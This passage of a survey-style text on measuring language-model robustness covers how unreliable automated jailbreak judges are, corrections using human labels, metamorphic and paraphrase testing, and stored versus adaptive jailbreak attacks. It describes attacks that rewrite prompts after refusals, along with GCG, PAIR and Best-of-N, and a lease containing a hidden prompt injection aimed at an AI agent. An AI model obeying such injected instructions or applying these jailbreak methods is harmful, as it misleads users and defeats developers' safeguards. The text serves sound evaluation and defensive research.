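Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. They used 2,746 of the replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. Many scores were close to that. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

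Moving the judges' cut-off scores would not have helped much. AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Judge errors also changed which attack looked best. In the case that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest ASR until they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, which moved it to last place. A likely reason is that Best-of-N makes so many tries that false alarms accumulate. But the correction is probably too harsh, because precision describes a single flagged reply, and when the judge flags several replies to the same request, at least one is more likely to be a real failure.

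Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. On several requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. The judges evidently share weaknesses, so a majority vote would not remove the errors.

### What the coin flip applies to

The near-random accuracy applies only to replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This filter removed the obvious refusals, which most attack attempts produce and almost any judge can recognise.

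Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies. StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful, and the other 9,000 are plain refusals. A second judge guesses at random on the 1,000 flagged replies but wrongly flags only 1% of the refusals. Its accuracy is 50% on those 1,000 replies and 94% on all 10,000. Its FPR over all the acceptable replies is about 5%, which is far below the 50% expected from random guessing but still enough to ruin a test with many tries.

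This selection probably explains much of the difference from Gao's results, where the HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues put more weight on changes in the replies, including distortions caused by attacks, but the 45% accuracy was for plain requests, which involve no attack. Because of the filter, the study also can't show how many real failures StrongREJECT missed.

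The human ratings recorded whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its answer was correct. A judge that scores usable help could therefore disagree with the ratings without being wrong. That difference doesn't explain StrongREJECT's false alarms, because the replies that people rated harmless mostly refused or evaded the request, so a judge of usefulness should have rated them harmless as well.

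Schwinn and colleagues also looked for requests that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest judge accuracy raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%, although one caption gives the starting figure as 53%. They used the same verdicts to choose the 41 requests and to calculate the 70%, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new replies. A test limited to easy cases may also leave out subtler harms, such as propaganda.

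Judges are much more accurate when a successful attack leaves a visible trace. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, people checked two judges' verdicts against records of what the agents had done. They reviewed equal numbers of supposed successes and failures, and agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's. In every error they found, the judge had reported a success although the attack hadn't had the required effect.

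### Errors that differ between models and attacks

A judge with the same TPR and FPR everywhere would distort every one-shot ASR but still rank models correctly on average, provided its TPR was above its FPR. But judges' error rates vary, so the rankings can also be wrong.

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT judge, on 5,269,564 replies from ten attacks and 25 models. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate. An attack counted as successful if any of its tries worked, so small differences in the judges' false positive rates could add up.

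In the comparison described earlier, an automated judge found OpenAI's o1 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at handling harmful requests, with a p-value of 0.004. When people checked the replies, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to 0.38. The judge had underestimated Claude by 11 points and o1 by only 4.5. Significance tests account only for chance, so they can't detect that a judge underestimates one model more than another.

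Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed which of two models looked more vulnerable to an attack. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. The same study found that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of replying safely, which both kinds of judge often misclassified as a failure. Attacks can also cause misjudgments, since strings of odd tokens may lead a model to write confused replies that a judge then counts as harmful.

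A reply's style can change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched those for the originals almost perfectly. But the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful replies when they read like stories, up from 12%. Its FPR also fell from 22% to 14%, so the reported ASR would drop from 55% to 39% even though the replies were just as harmful. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because only 50 replies were harmful. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harmful replies in the story style, but it flagged slightly more harmless ones.

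In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges that compare two replies and choose the safer one. In one experiment, both replies contained the same harmful text and differed only in that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic reply safer.

The effect was much smaller in a more realistic comparison between replies from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, while swapping the order in which the judge saw the replies changed it by up to 29. Most judges favoured apologies, but one, Command R, marked them down. Judges that agreed more often with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such details, so a judge that scores well on an ordinary set of human labels may still be swayed by them.

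People can also manipulate judges deliberately, in which case a low ASR may mean only that the judge was fooled.

### When judges apply different definitions

Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions more than mistakes. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to assess replies on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. They used replies to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and to 56 requests about more obvious harms such as violence. They also translated everything from English into five other languages.

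In English, the judges agreed 74% of the time on whether the advice was safe. However, judges that nearly always give the same verdict will often agree by chance. If two judges each call 95% of replies safe at random, they agree about 90% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was −0.04 for the safety of the advice, 0.60 for the safety of replies about violence and similar harms, and 0.90 for whether those replies were refusals.

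Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated areas. The other judges mostly disagreed. GPT-4o mini, which had also written all the replies, gave the same safety verdict on every piece of advice in all six languages. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right, and the answer would depend on the policy anyway.

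The tenant's question about leaving early is a request for legal advice, so it is closer to the first group of requests than the second. A closer reading of one judge's verdicts also suggests that it was better at detecting what a reply contained than what it had left out. It rated some English replies safe although they lacked a warning, but rated the Hindi translations unsafe for the same omission. A judge with this weakness might not detect that an attack had led the chatbot to leave out an important legal deadline.

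### Checking the judge by hand

Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a small sample, such as 100 replies, for each new attack or defence. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. A hundred labels will expose a judge that fails badly, but they are too few to correct the results precisely. If 50 of the replies are real failures and the judge catches 45, the estimated true positive rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Checking 100 replies for every combination of ten attacks and 25 models would take 25,000 labels.

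On a robust model, 100 random replies may include only one or two real failures, too few to estimate the TPR. Testers can instead sample flagged and unflagged replies separately. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the replies from the tenant's chatbot. People read 100 flagged replies and find 60 real failures, then read 100 unflagged ones and find one. The estimated true failure rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1%, or 6.9%. Reading only the flagged replies would give 6% and would not show how many failures the judge missed.

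Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting an attack as successful. If 22% of flagged replies are real failures and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real rises from 22% with one flagged reply to 71% with five and 92% with ten. But the errors may not be independent, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply may wrongly flag the next nine for the same reason. Also, with an FPR of 1%, an attack that makes 10,000 tries will collect about 100 flagged replies even from a model that never fails. Somebody therefore still needs to read the replies when several are flagged.

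A panel of judges is another common suggestion. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel agreed better with people and was less sensitive to superficial details, though they still affected it.

### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference uses them to estimate the failure rate directly, and then uses the judge's verdicts on a much larger sample to improve the estimate:

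estimate = human rate on the small sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose people label 200 of the chatbot's replies and find that 30% are failures. The judge flags 40% of the same 200, but only 37% of another 10,000. The small sample therefore seems to contain slightly more failures than usual. The estimate, in percent, is 30 + λ(37 − 40), which is 27% when λ is 1. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are nearly worthless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

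In Fiedler's simulations, one version of prediction-powered inference stayed fairly accurate as the judge got worse, while the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates sometimes did worse than no correction. But prediction-powered inference needs human labels for each model, and sharing error rates is meant to avoid collecting those.

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled sample and the test have different failure rates, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. For comparing attacks, however, assuming that the judge's error rates are stable seems riskier than assuming equal failure rates, because the judge's error rates vary so much between models and attacks. Testers can also avoid the bias in prediction-powered inference by labelling a random sample of the test's replies.

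A developer may only need to know whether a model passes a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) introduces a test that adjusts the limit instead of the result. If the developer accepts a true failure rate of 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected ASR at the limit is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 6.4%. The developer then compares the measured ASR with 6.4%, leaving a margin for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR.

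All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that errors in the labels carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. The effect can be large when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are real failures, people mislabel 5% of the failures and 5% of the acceptable replies, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. People will label 140 replies as failures: 95 real ones and 45 that are acceptable. The judge will flag about 90 of those 140, so its TPR will appear to be 64%. Having a second person check the replies labelled as failures would remove most of this error. Testers can also correct for labelling errors mathematically if they know how often people make them and those errors are unrelated to the judge's.

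### The case for using judges anyway

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view. Language is ambiguous, so even precise rules won't settle every borderline reply. Researchers keep refining their definitions and training judges to apply them, and no other approach is practical at this scale. One person reading a reply a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to read 5.27 million replies.

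Some evidence suggests that judges are improving. On the original replies in Eiras and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 was right 92% of the time and WildGuard 93%, compared with 83% for the older HarmBench classifier. However, Eiras and colleagues note that the newer judges may have trained on these or similar examples. Many of the judges in these studies are also small or dated, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current leading model would perform as a judge.

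Beyer and colleagues also mention image generation, which advanced rapidly even though researchers criticised its standard metrics. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone can see that a picture has improved, but a developer who looks at a few replies won't notice that a chatbot's failure rate has fallen from 2% to 1%.

Having too many replies to label by hand is a good reason to use automated judges but a weak reason never to check them, because a person labelling one reply a minute can label 200 in less than half a working day.

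## Testing by comparing a model's outputs with each other

A judge and the people who check it both have to decide whether a particular reply is acceptable. Software engineers can sometimes avoid judging individual outputs by running a program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent with each other.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any way to tell whether a program's output is correct. For the film reviews, the labels were the oracle. When there is no oracle, or using one takes too much time or money, testers face the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the problem as particularly severe for language models because a question can have many acceptable answers.

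Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, checks whether a program's output changes as it should when the input changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives squaring as an example. A tester may not know the square of 1,234, but −1,234 must have the same square. If a program returns 1,522,756 for one and 1,522,765 for the other, at least one result is wrong.

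A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

- x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and f is the program or model.
- R_i is the input relation, such as "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁".
- R_o is the output relation, such as "the two outputs are the same".

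The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input and runs the model on both. If the input relation holds but the output relation doesn't, the model has violated the rule. Zheng and colleagues use a broader definition in which the follow-up input can depend on the first output, so a tester could quote a chatbot's reply back to it in the next question.

Some relations require the output to stay the same (invariance), and others require it to change in a particular way (a directional relation). Suppose a model has to decide whether the statement "The tenant may sublet" follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither:

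| Version | Premise | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The lease allows subletting. | Not needed |
| Paraphrase | The lease permits subletting. | Same as the source |
| Negation | The lease does not allow subletting. | Different from the source |

In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that a description of a man playing did not establish that he was performing, but it gave the opposite answer after the input was paraphrased.

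Rules about language have exceptions, unlike rules about squaring. For example, "The tenant's dog barked" and "The tenant's dog did not bark" both imply that the tenant has a dog. A tester who expected every negation to change the verdict would mistakenly record a fault.

### What 36 relations found

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations from 44 of them, covering 24 language tasks. They built a tool, LLMORPH, that applies 36 of these relations, and used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text.

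The models' outputs violated the relation in 18% of 561,267 tests, each consisting of a source input and its follow-up. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It ranged from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relationships.

Failure rates for individual relations varied much more, from almost 0% to 80%. The models hardly ever broke the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, A should not contradict C. They failed 80% of the time when the test swapped two people or things whose relationship runs one way. For example, a model that says Anna is Ben's landlord should also say that Ben is Anna's tenant.

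A later paper on the tool itself, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), includes an example from GPT-4o. The model was given a text stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", which was correct because the text didn't name any. When the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". LLMORPH flagged the pair without needing a label for the correct answer.

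### The 937 violations

Cho and colleagues then read 937 of the violations, though their results section gives the number as 967. About 60% were real faults. They had picked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds counted as much as common ones. Multiplying 18% by 60% therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the models really failed.

Bad transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. Some edits changed too much, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul", and others changed too little for a relation that expected a different answer. Human audits of synonym attacks had found the same problem in edits meant to preserve meaning.

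Most of the other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMORPH scores the similarity of free-text answers from their embeddings. By default, it treats two answers as equivalent if they score above 0.8 and as different if below 0.4. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because LLMORPH did not match "unknown" with another way of saying that the text gave no answer. In naming relationships, 24% arose because two different answers were both correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and successor of Charles I.

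The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so a tester can do much better than the average by choosing relations carefully. Repeating the test helps less, because a question garbled by the transformation is still garbled on every run. When Cho and colleagues ran the failing tests ten times, 21% of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad transformations.

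### How much meaning an attack destroys

Longer outputs are rarely identical, so testers need to measure how far they differ. An early proposal came from machine translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, count an attack as successful only if it destroys more meaning in the translation than in the original sentence. They calculate

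d = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

S = s(x, x̂) + d

- x is the original sentence and x̂ is the attacked one.
- y_M and ŷ_M are the model's translations of x and x̂, and y is a human reference translation of x.
- s is a similarity score from 0 to 1.
- d is the relative loss in the translation's score, or zero if the score didn't fall.

The attack succeeds if S is above 1, that is, if d is larger than the meaning lost from the input, 1 − s(x, x̂).

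Suppose an attack leaves the input 85% similar to the original, and the translation's score falls by 30%, from 0.60 to 0.42. S is then 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15, so the attack succeeds. If the same loss had required an edit that left the input only 65% similar, S would be 0.95 and the attack would fail.

This changed which attack looked best. On one Czech-to-English model, replacing three words with any others cut the translation score by 25%, while scrambling letters inside three words cut it by 24%. But the replacements left the input only 70% similar to the original, compared with 83% for the scrambling, so S was 0.96 for the replacements and 1.07 for the scrambling.

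Michel and colleagues set s to chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, though the more common BLEU did worse. In one of their examples, the model translated a misspelled French sentence about July 1969 as "This is. in 1969." The translation omitted the month, but the measure showed no loss, probably because the reference also began with "This is". Adding the two numbers also assumes that a lost point of similarity means the same thing in both languages.

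The method still needs the reference y, which the tenant's chatbot doesn't have. A tester could compare the attacked reply with the chatbot's original reply instead, but two good replies to the same question may also score far below 1.

### Evaluation from unlabelled text

Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data!*, need neither references nor labels. In their method, self-supervised evaluation, a program takes ordinary text, makes a simple change, and measures how far the model's output moves:

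score = A{ M(f(x), f(x′)) }

M compares the outputs for the original text x and the changed text x′, and A combines the results, usually by averaging.

Jain and colleagues test factual knowledge by inserting "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were" in a sentence from Wikipedia. If a model has learned the fact, the negated sentence should have a higher log-perplexity than the original. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token. For some models it changes a lot wherever "not" is added, so the researchers also insert the word into sentences from books, where it makes no known fact false, and subtract the average size of the change there.

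For example, suppose inserting "not" raises the log-perplexity of "April is the fourth month of the year" from 2.0 to 2.5, and raises that of another factual sentence from 2.4 to 2.7. The sensitivity score is the average rise, 0.4. Suppose also that inserting "not" into two sentences from novels raises the log-perplexity of one by 0.1 and lowers that of the other by 0.2. The average size of those changes is 0.15, and subtracting it from 0.4 gives a normalised score of 0.25.

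Across many models, these scores closely tracked accuracy on TriviaQA, a labelled quiz, with some exceptions. An instruction-trained model from the company Cohere did well on the quiz but had a low sensitivity score. It answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is *not*. A very small OpenAI model had the opposite problem and changed nearly every answer when "not" appeared, so a high score doesn't always mean a model knows more.

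The test works only on text that is mostly true, such as a medical textbook, which rules out fan fiction. It can use this morning's news, which no model has memorised. However, it measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence someone else wrote, which is only indirect evidence about the quality of the model's own replies. Another of Jain and colleagues' tests examines replies directly, by adding swear words to the prompt and counting how often the reply also contains swearing.

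### The same question in other words

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They screened the paraphrases more carefully than most researchers do, removing any that were too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. Human reviewers read about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing.

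Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but many changes on individual questions cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across different wordings of each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by half a point, but changed the result from that of the original wording on 16% of the questions. The largest share of results changed for any model and test was 23%.

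Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets produced at least two different results. That percentage is easy to over-interpret because it grows with the number of paraphrases per set. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the result, about 40% of the sets would include a change.

Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. The second figure is a better guide to reliability for the tenant, who will ask once, in words nobody tested. Both figures require labels, but a tester can measure disagreement between short answers without labels.

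### Subtracting ordinary randomness

A model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a tester asks the tenant's chatbot 500 yes-or-no questions about leases, twice each, and the two answers disagree for 12% of the questions. When the tester alters the prompt before the second run, they disagree for 20%. Only the 8-point increase is evidence that the alteration had an effect. The margin of error on that increase is about 4.5 points, but with 100 questions it would be about 10, too large to rule out chance.

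This baseline is still needed when the temperature is set to 0. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which identical requests produced different outputs even when the model was supposed to pick the most likely token every time.

Many published figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three rewordings of its instructions, the model gave the same label as it had under the original 89%, 87% and 84% of the time. These figures alone don't show how much of the disagreement came from the rewording.

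Cho and colleagues concluded that randomness was not a major concern, because 62% of the violations recurred in most of the ten runs. But they repeated only the tests that had already failed. One of their 36 relations checks the effect of randomness more directly, because it leaves the input unchanged and expects the same answer. The models violated it 10% of the time, compared with 17% for paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points, and probably somewhat more, because a larger share of the paraphrase tests came from the two tasks where violations were rarest.

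Subtracting the disagreement between two runs of the original prompt can also hide a real effect. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" to a question half the time, so two runs disagree 50% of the time, and an altered prompt makes it answer "yes" 90% of the time. An original run and an altered run also disagree 50% of the time, so the excess is zero. Running the altered prompt twice as well fixes this. Those two runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average baseline is 34% and the excess is 16 points.

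*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, warns that randomness in a judge's answers makes its sensitivity to wording look smaller than it is. One judge gave different answers to more than a fifth of prompts when they were repeated unchanged. Even so, when the judges rated the coherence of texts, rewording their instructions reduced agreement by about 0.18 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, than repeating the same instructions did.

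A tester who wants to know why an edit had an effect needs a different baseline, such as the effect of a paraphrase. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They also re-examined a benchmark that had reported such effects and found that only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method did detect bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

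However, if a harmless paraphrase changes a model's answer, that is itself a robustness failure. Suppose a chatbot's answers disagree 12% of the time when the same prompt is repeated, 18% after a harmless rewording and 20% after an attack. The attack raises disagreement by 8 percentage points over repetition, but almost any rewording could account for 6 of them.

### Randomness in free text

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend the comparison to replies that aren't simply "yes" or "no":

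1. Sample the same number of replies to the original prompt and to the altered one.
2. Convert each reply to an embedding. Calculate the similarity between every pair of original replies, and between each original reply and each altered one.
3. Measure how much these two sets of similarity scores differ.
4. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times, repeating the calculation each time.

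If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1%.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked a medical question with and without an instruction to adopt a role. Four medical roles, including doctor and nurse, made no significant difference to GPT-4's replies, but "comedian" did. A non-significant result shows only that the test detected no change, and they found changes harder to detect when the prompt was longer. The test may therefore miss the effect of a sentence hidden in a 20-page lease.

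### When the model is consistently wrong

If the chatbot tells every tenant that they can leave without notice, however they ask, it passes every paraphrase test. Cho and colleagues' datasets had labels, so they could check how often this sort of thing happened. The last column below follows from their rounded figures:

| Task | Wrong answers to the source input | Share of those that violated a relation |
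|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 13% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29% | 21% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 28% |
| Naming a relationship | 87% | 34% |

The 87% figure is unreliable because the labels allowed only one of several valid answers. In question answering, the tests missed about seven of every eight wrong answers. Virtual adversarial training, which also compares a model with itself, has the same weakness.

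Directional relations catch some of these errors. A negation test catches a model that answers "Fish" to every question, but it may miss one that is consistently wrong about notice periods, because that model's answers can still change as expected under negation.

A jailbreak test that compares outputs also misses failures that occur in both. If the chatbot refuses a plain request for help with forgery but answers a reworded one, the pair violates an invariance relation. If it helps both times, the pair passes, even though it should have refused both requests.

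### When the answer should change

An invariance test is wrong for an edit that changes the facts, such as the tenant adding that they have already given notice.

The simplest directional relation only requires the output to differ. In tests by Cho and colleagues, models violated this relation 27% of the time when a negation was added to the input. The requirement is weak, since a model can pass by replacing one wrong answer with another. Sometimes a tester can specify exactly how the output should change. If the tenant has five months left and asks how much rent remains, raising the rent in the question by £100 a month should raise the total by £500, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct total.

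Rauba and colleagues suggest testing a model with both edits that should change its answer and edits that should not. In questions about heart disease, changing a patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing their cholesterol enough to put them in another risk group should. Using both kinds of edit catches a model that ignores every edit, which would pass a test that changed only names. Someone still has to decide which edits should change the answer, and for legal or medical questions that may take an expert.

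### When somebody has to judge whether two replies match

A single similarity score for two pages of advice can easily miss a "not" that reverses the meaning, as BLEU did with the advice on subletting. Terragni points out that such a score becomes part of the oracle, so the tester again depends on a measure that is sometimes wrong.

The tester could narrow the task by extracting the notice period, the cost of leaving and whether subletting is possible, and comparing the replies on each point separately. Zheng and colleagues describe MetaRAG, a system that similarly breaks an answer into single factual claims and checks altered versions of each against the documents the model was using.

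Subtracting the randomness baseline also removes some of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge detects 90% of real disagreements and reports a disagreement in 10% of matching pairs. If the true disagreement rates are 12% for the baseline and 20% under attack, the judge reports 19.6% and 26%. The difference is 6.4 points, fairly close to the true 8. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on both sets of pairs, and an attack that makes the replies longer or stranger may change its accuracy.

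Comparing outputs is particularly useful for detecting an attack in which a landlord hides an instruction in a lease, telling the agent to describe the terms as fair. A program that checks whether the agent saved a summary or sent an email can't detect this attack. But a tester who has a copy of the lease without the instruction can compare several summaries of each version. If summaries of the altered lease favour the landlord by more than summaries of the same version usually vary, the injection has worked. Someone still has to judge which of two summaries favours the landlord more, but this doesn't require defining a perfect summary.

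### What these comparisons can replace

Metamorphic tests can replace much of the routine checking that would otherwise need new labels. Terragni recommends running the same relations whenever the model or its instructions change and watching whether the violation rate rises. False alarms matter less for this comparison, provided their rate stays about the same. The tests can also find faults that cannot be found using labels on the original questions alone. In 11% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the source answer was correct but the pair of answers violated the relation, often because the follow-up answer was wrong.

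Comparing outputs can't replace a decision about what the chatbot ought to say. Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to choose which inputs people should label. If a developer has 10,000 questions and 18% of the pairs violate a relation, people would read 1,800 pairs instead of 10,000. People should also read a random sample of the pairs that passed, because in these experiments the passing pairs contained more than twice as many wrong source answers as the violating pairs.

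## Testing when attacks, prompts and models keep changing

Comparing outputs, like every other test so far, covers only the inputs that somebody thinks of trying. Researchers testing image classifiers could at least say which inputs counted, because they limited how much the attacker could change each picture, but prompts have no comparable limit.

### Why pictures had a limit

A digital picture stores each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Rando and colleagues give a typical rule from image research, under which an attacker can change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. People can hardly see a change that small, so a picture labelled "cat" still shows a cat.

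The rule also gave everyone the same problem to solve. If one classifier gets 50% of pictures right under the strongest known attack within the limit and another gets 60%, researchers can call the second more robust without arguing about what an attacker may do. Rando and colleagues describe staying correct within the limit as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A classifier that passes this test might still fail on a rotated picture.

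Limiting how much an attacker could change a picture made sense because changing the picture can change the right answer. A language model should never give working instructions for forging a signature, whatever the user types, so every prompt that produces them counts as an attack.

Attackers have even more freedom with open models. They can retrain the model or delete parts of it, and they don't care if it loses its other abilities as long as it writes the harmful text. In image research this attack would have been trivial, since anybody can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

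Testers can still set their own limit, such as a maximum prompt length. The limit makes tests easier to compare, but real attackers have no reason to respect it.

### Two explanations for a low attack success rate

In their case for simpler objectives, Schwinn and colleagues define robustness by the worst result an attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

Here C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use in place of x, f is the model, and d measures how much its output changes. An attack finds one bad input, so the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate would give an upper bound, but for a chatbot C(x) contains every possible prompt, and no useful certificate covers them all. Testers therefore have only the lower bound that attacks provide.

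Similarly, an attack success rate is a lower bound on how often the best possible attacker would succeed on the same requests with the same resources. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, for instance, a test with GCG alone would have given a rate of 36%, although PAIR succeeded 98% of the time. The bound can fail if the judge counts failed attacks as successes, because the reported rate may then exceed the true one.

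A high attack success rate shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate can mean either that the model is strong or that the test was weak. Image researchers could tell the difference by removing the limit on how much an attack could change the picture. If the attack still failed, the test was faulty, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, where even unlimited automated attacks often fail without a lot of manual work.

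A reasonable substitute is to run the attack on a model that should be vulnerable, such as one without safety training. If the attack succeeds, it isn't broken, but it may still be mediocre, since an attack can beat an undefended model and miss the weaknesses of a defended one.

### Stored prompts and adaptive attacks

The easiest test is to replay stored attack prompts. Suppose a tester collects 500 jailbreak prompts in January and 150 of them work on the tenant's chatbot, a success rate of 30%. The developer then trains the model to refuse those prompts, and in June only five work, a rate of 1%. But the rate may have fallen only because the model has learned to refuse these specific prompts. An attacker who rewords them might succeed nearly as often as in January.

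*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks that changed in response to refusals succeeded far more often than fixed ones on three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a language model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

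Testing with only the fixed disguises would have made these models look almost unbreakable. The exact rates are less certain, because five judges can all make the same mistake. The early successes also don't show that extra attempts are useless in general, since a better attacker might gain more from them.

The study calls an attack adaptive if it changes in response to the model's replies. Researchers who test defences usually reserve the term for attacks designed to get around a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. PAIR, for example, is adaptive only in the first sense. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences, although the original reports on those defences had given near-zero success rates.

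Stored prompts remain popular because adapting an attack takes skilled work. According to Schwinn and colleagues, a few standard techniques could break most defences for image classifiers, but no similarly small set exists for language models. Results from adaptive attacks are also harder to compare, because each defence faces a different attack and a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker didn't find an attack that works.

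### Fixed lists of requests

Most jailbreak tests also apply attacks to a fixed list of harmful requests. These lists are small and sometimes overlap. Beyer and colleagues note that the 100 requests in JailbreakBench overlap with the 520 in AdvBench, so two papers whose results seem to confirm each other may have used some of the same requests. Researchers also shorten the lists, often without saying which requests they kept or why.

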